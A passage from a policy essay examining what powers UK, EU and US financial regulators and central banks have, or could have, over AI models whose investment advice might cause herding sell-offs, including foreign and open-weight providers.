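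The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a clear duty to prevent systemic risk but limited direct powers. It can order regulators to use certain tools, which currently concern bank capital and mortgages. It can also recommend almost anything else, and the FCA must comply or explain why not. The Treasury could give the committee a new tool with Parliament's approval. The committee would still not gain control of a chatbot, because it would act through regulators and the firms they license.

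A little-noticed power in UK law lets the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, demand information from a company that serves regulated firms if the service, or the way the company provides it, seriously threatens financial stability. Unlike the rules on critical third parties, this power does not require a failure. But the authority would need evidence of a serious threat before using it, and that evidence may be found only in the data it wants to request.

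The EU routinely collects better data on suppliers. Under DORA, financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and report it to the authorities. A supervisor could use these registers to see which firms buy from which AI company, though it would still have to ask the firms which models they use and how much client money is invested on the models' advice.

National authorities in the EU have little room to add permanent duties for advisers, because EU law sets most of the rules. ESMA has an emergency power to restrict a financial activity temporarily if the activity threatens the stability of part of the financial system and existing rules are inadequate. In 2018 it used this power to ban the sale to ordinary investors of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets. The power might work against a dangerous automatic trading practice, but it would be a poor basis for permanent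 diversity rules.

In the US, the SEC can require records from advisers and approve exchanges' circuit breakers, but a cap or diversity rule would face a serious legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down SEC rules on private funds because they exceeded the agency's powers over advisers. A year later the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. That proposal concerned firms that put their own interests ahead of investors', but herding can occur without such a conflict.

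### When the provider is abroad

Most leading models come from American or Chinese companies, so a national authority often has to act through the local firms that use them. It can also designate a foreign company directly. The UK's November designations include two American entities, BlackRock Financial Management and Bloomberg L.P. In the EU, financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the bloc only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation.

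Open-weight models, including many from China, are harder to regulate. A wealth app can download one and run it on its own computers without a contract with the developer. The app still has to follow its regulator's rules, but no outside company controls the model or can correct it. If a saver runs one at home, regulators can intervene only through the broker.

National rules also miss foreign investors in domestic markets. Suppose UK clients hold a quarter of the AI-advised money in UK shares, and everyone follows the advice equally. A UK rule that halved those clients' sales would cut total AI-driven sales by an eighth and, under the square-root rule, make the price fall about 6% smaller. A brake on the exchange would affect all orders there, wherever the advice came from, so cross-border investing would weaken it less.

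International coordination could close some of these gaps, but Mills observes that financial standard-setters are monitoring AI and publishing initial resources, and are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards. Sharing test results would be easier than agreeing on a cap. If confidentiality rules allowed it, the Bank of England could use the Commission's findings from evaluating a model, even though the Bank had no power to order the evaluation.

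### Should central banks have authority over AI companies?

The case for giving central banks more authority starts with the externality that AI users' combined trades impose on everyone else. An AI company has no duty to consider this effect, and a conduct regulator judges advice mainly by its effects on clients. A central bank is responsible for the whole financial system and may have to lend in a severe sell-off, so it has good reason to want influence before a crisis.

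One objection to letting a central bank order changes to a general model is that most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with finance. The changes could affect doctors, programmers and students, whose needs the bank has no expertise to judge. It might also deal with other dangers first. When Andrew Bailey explained to MPs in July why risks to financial stability had increased, he cited frontier AI's consequences for cyber risk, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

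Control over advice would also create a conflict of interest. During a bank run, the Bank of England would want depositors to stay calm, but a depositor with more money than deposit insurance covers may need to hear that the bank is weak. People ask chatbots whether interest rates are too high, and an authority that sets those rates should not be able to influence the answer. In the US, an order controlling a model's output could also violate the First Amendment.

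Oversight could also increase concentration, because banks might treat a central bank's supervision of a provider as an endorsement. Adrian sees the same danger in favouring a few approved providers.

Breeden and Woods (2026) told ministers that most participants at the Bank of England's roundtables with regulated firms saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. But the meetings were mainly about obstacles to adopting AI, and firms have little reason to request rules against a harm that falls mostly on others.

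A narrower power would avoid many of these objections. A central bank could be allowed to test a sealed copy of any widely used model and receive total figures on investment questions, but not to control the model's answers. Its access to conversations would need strict limits, and market regulators would remain responsible for slowing trades. But if a test showed that a popular chatbot would lead savers to pull money out of bond funds in the same week, the central bank could only warn the provider and help the funds prepare. It could not make the provider change anything.
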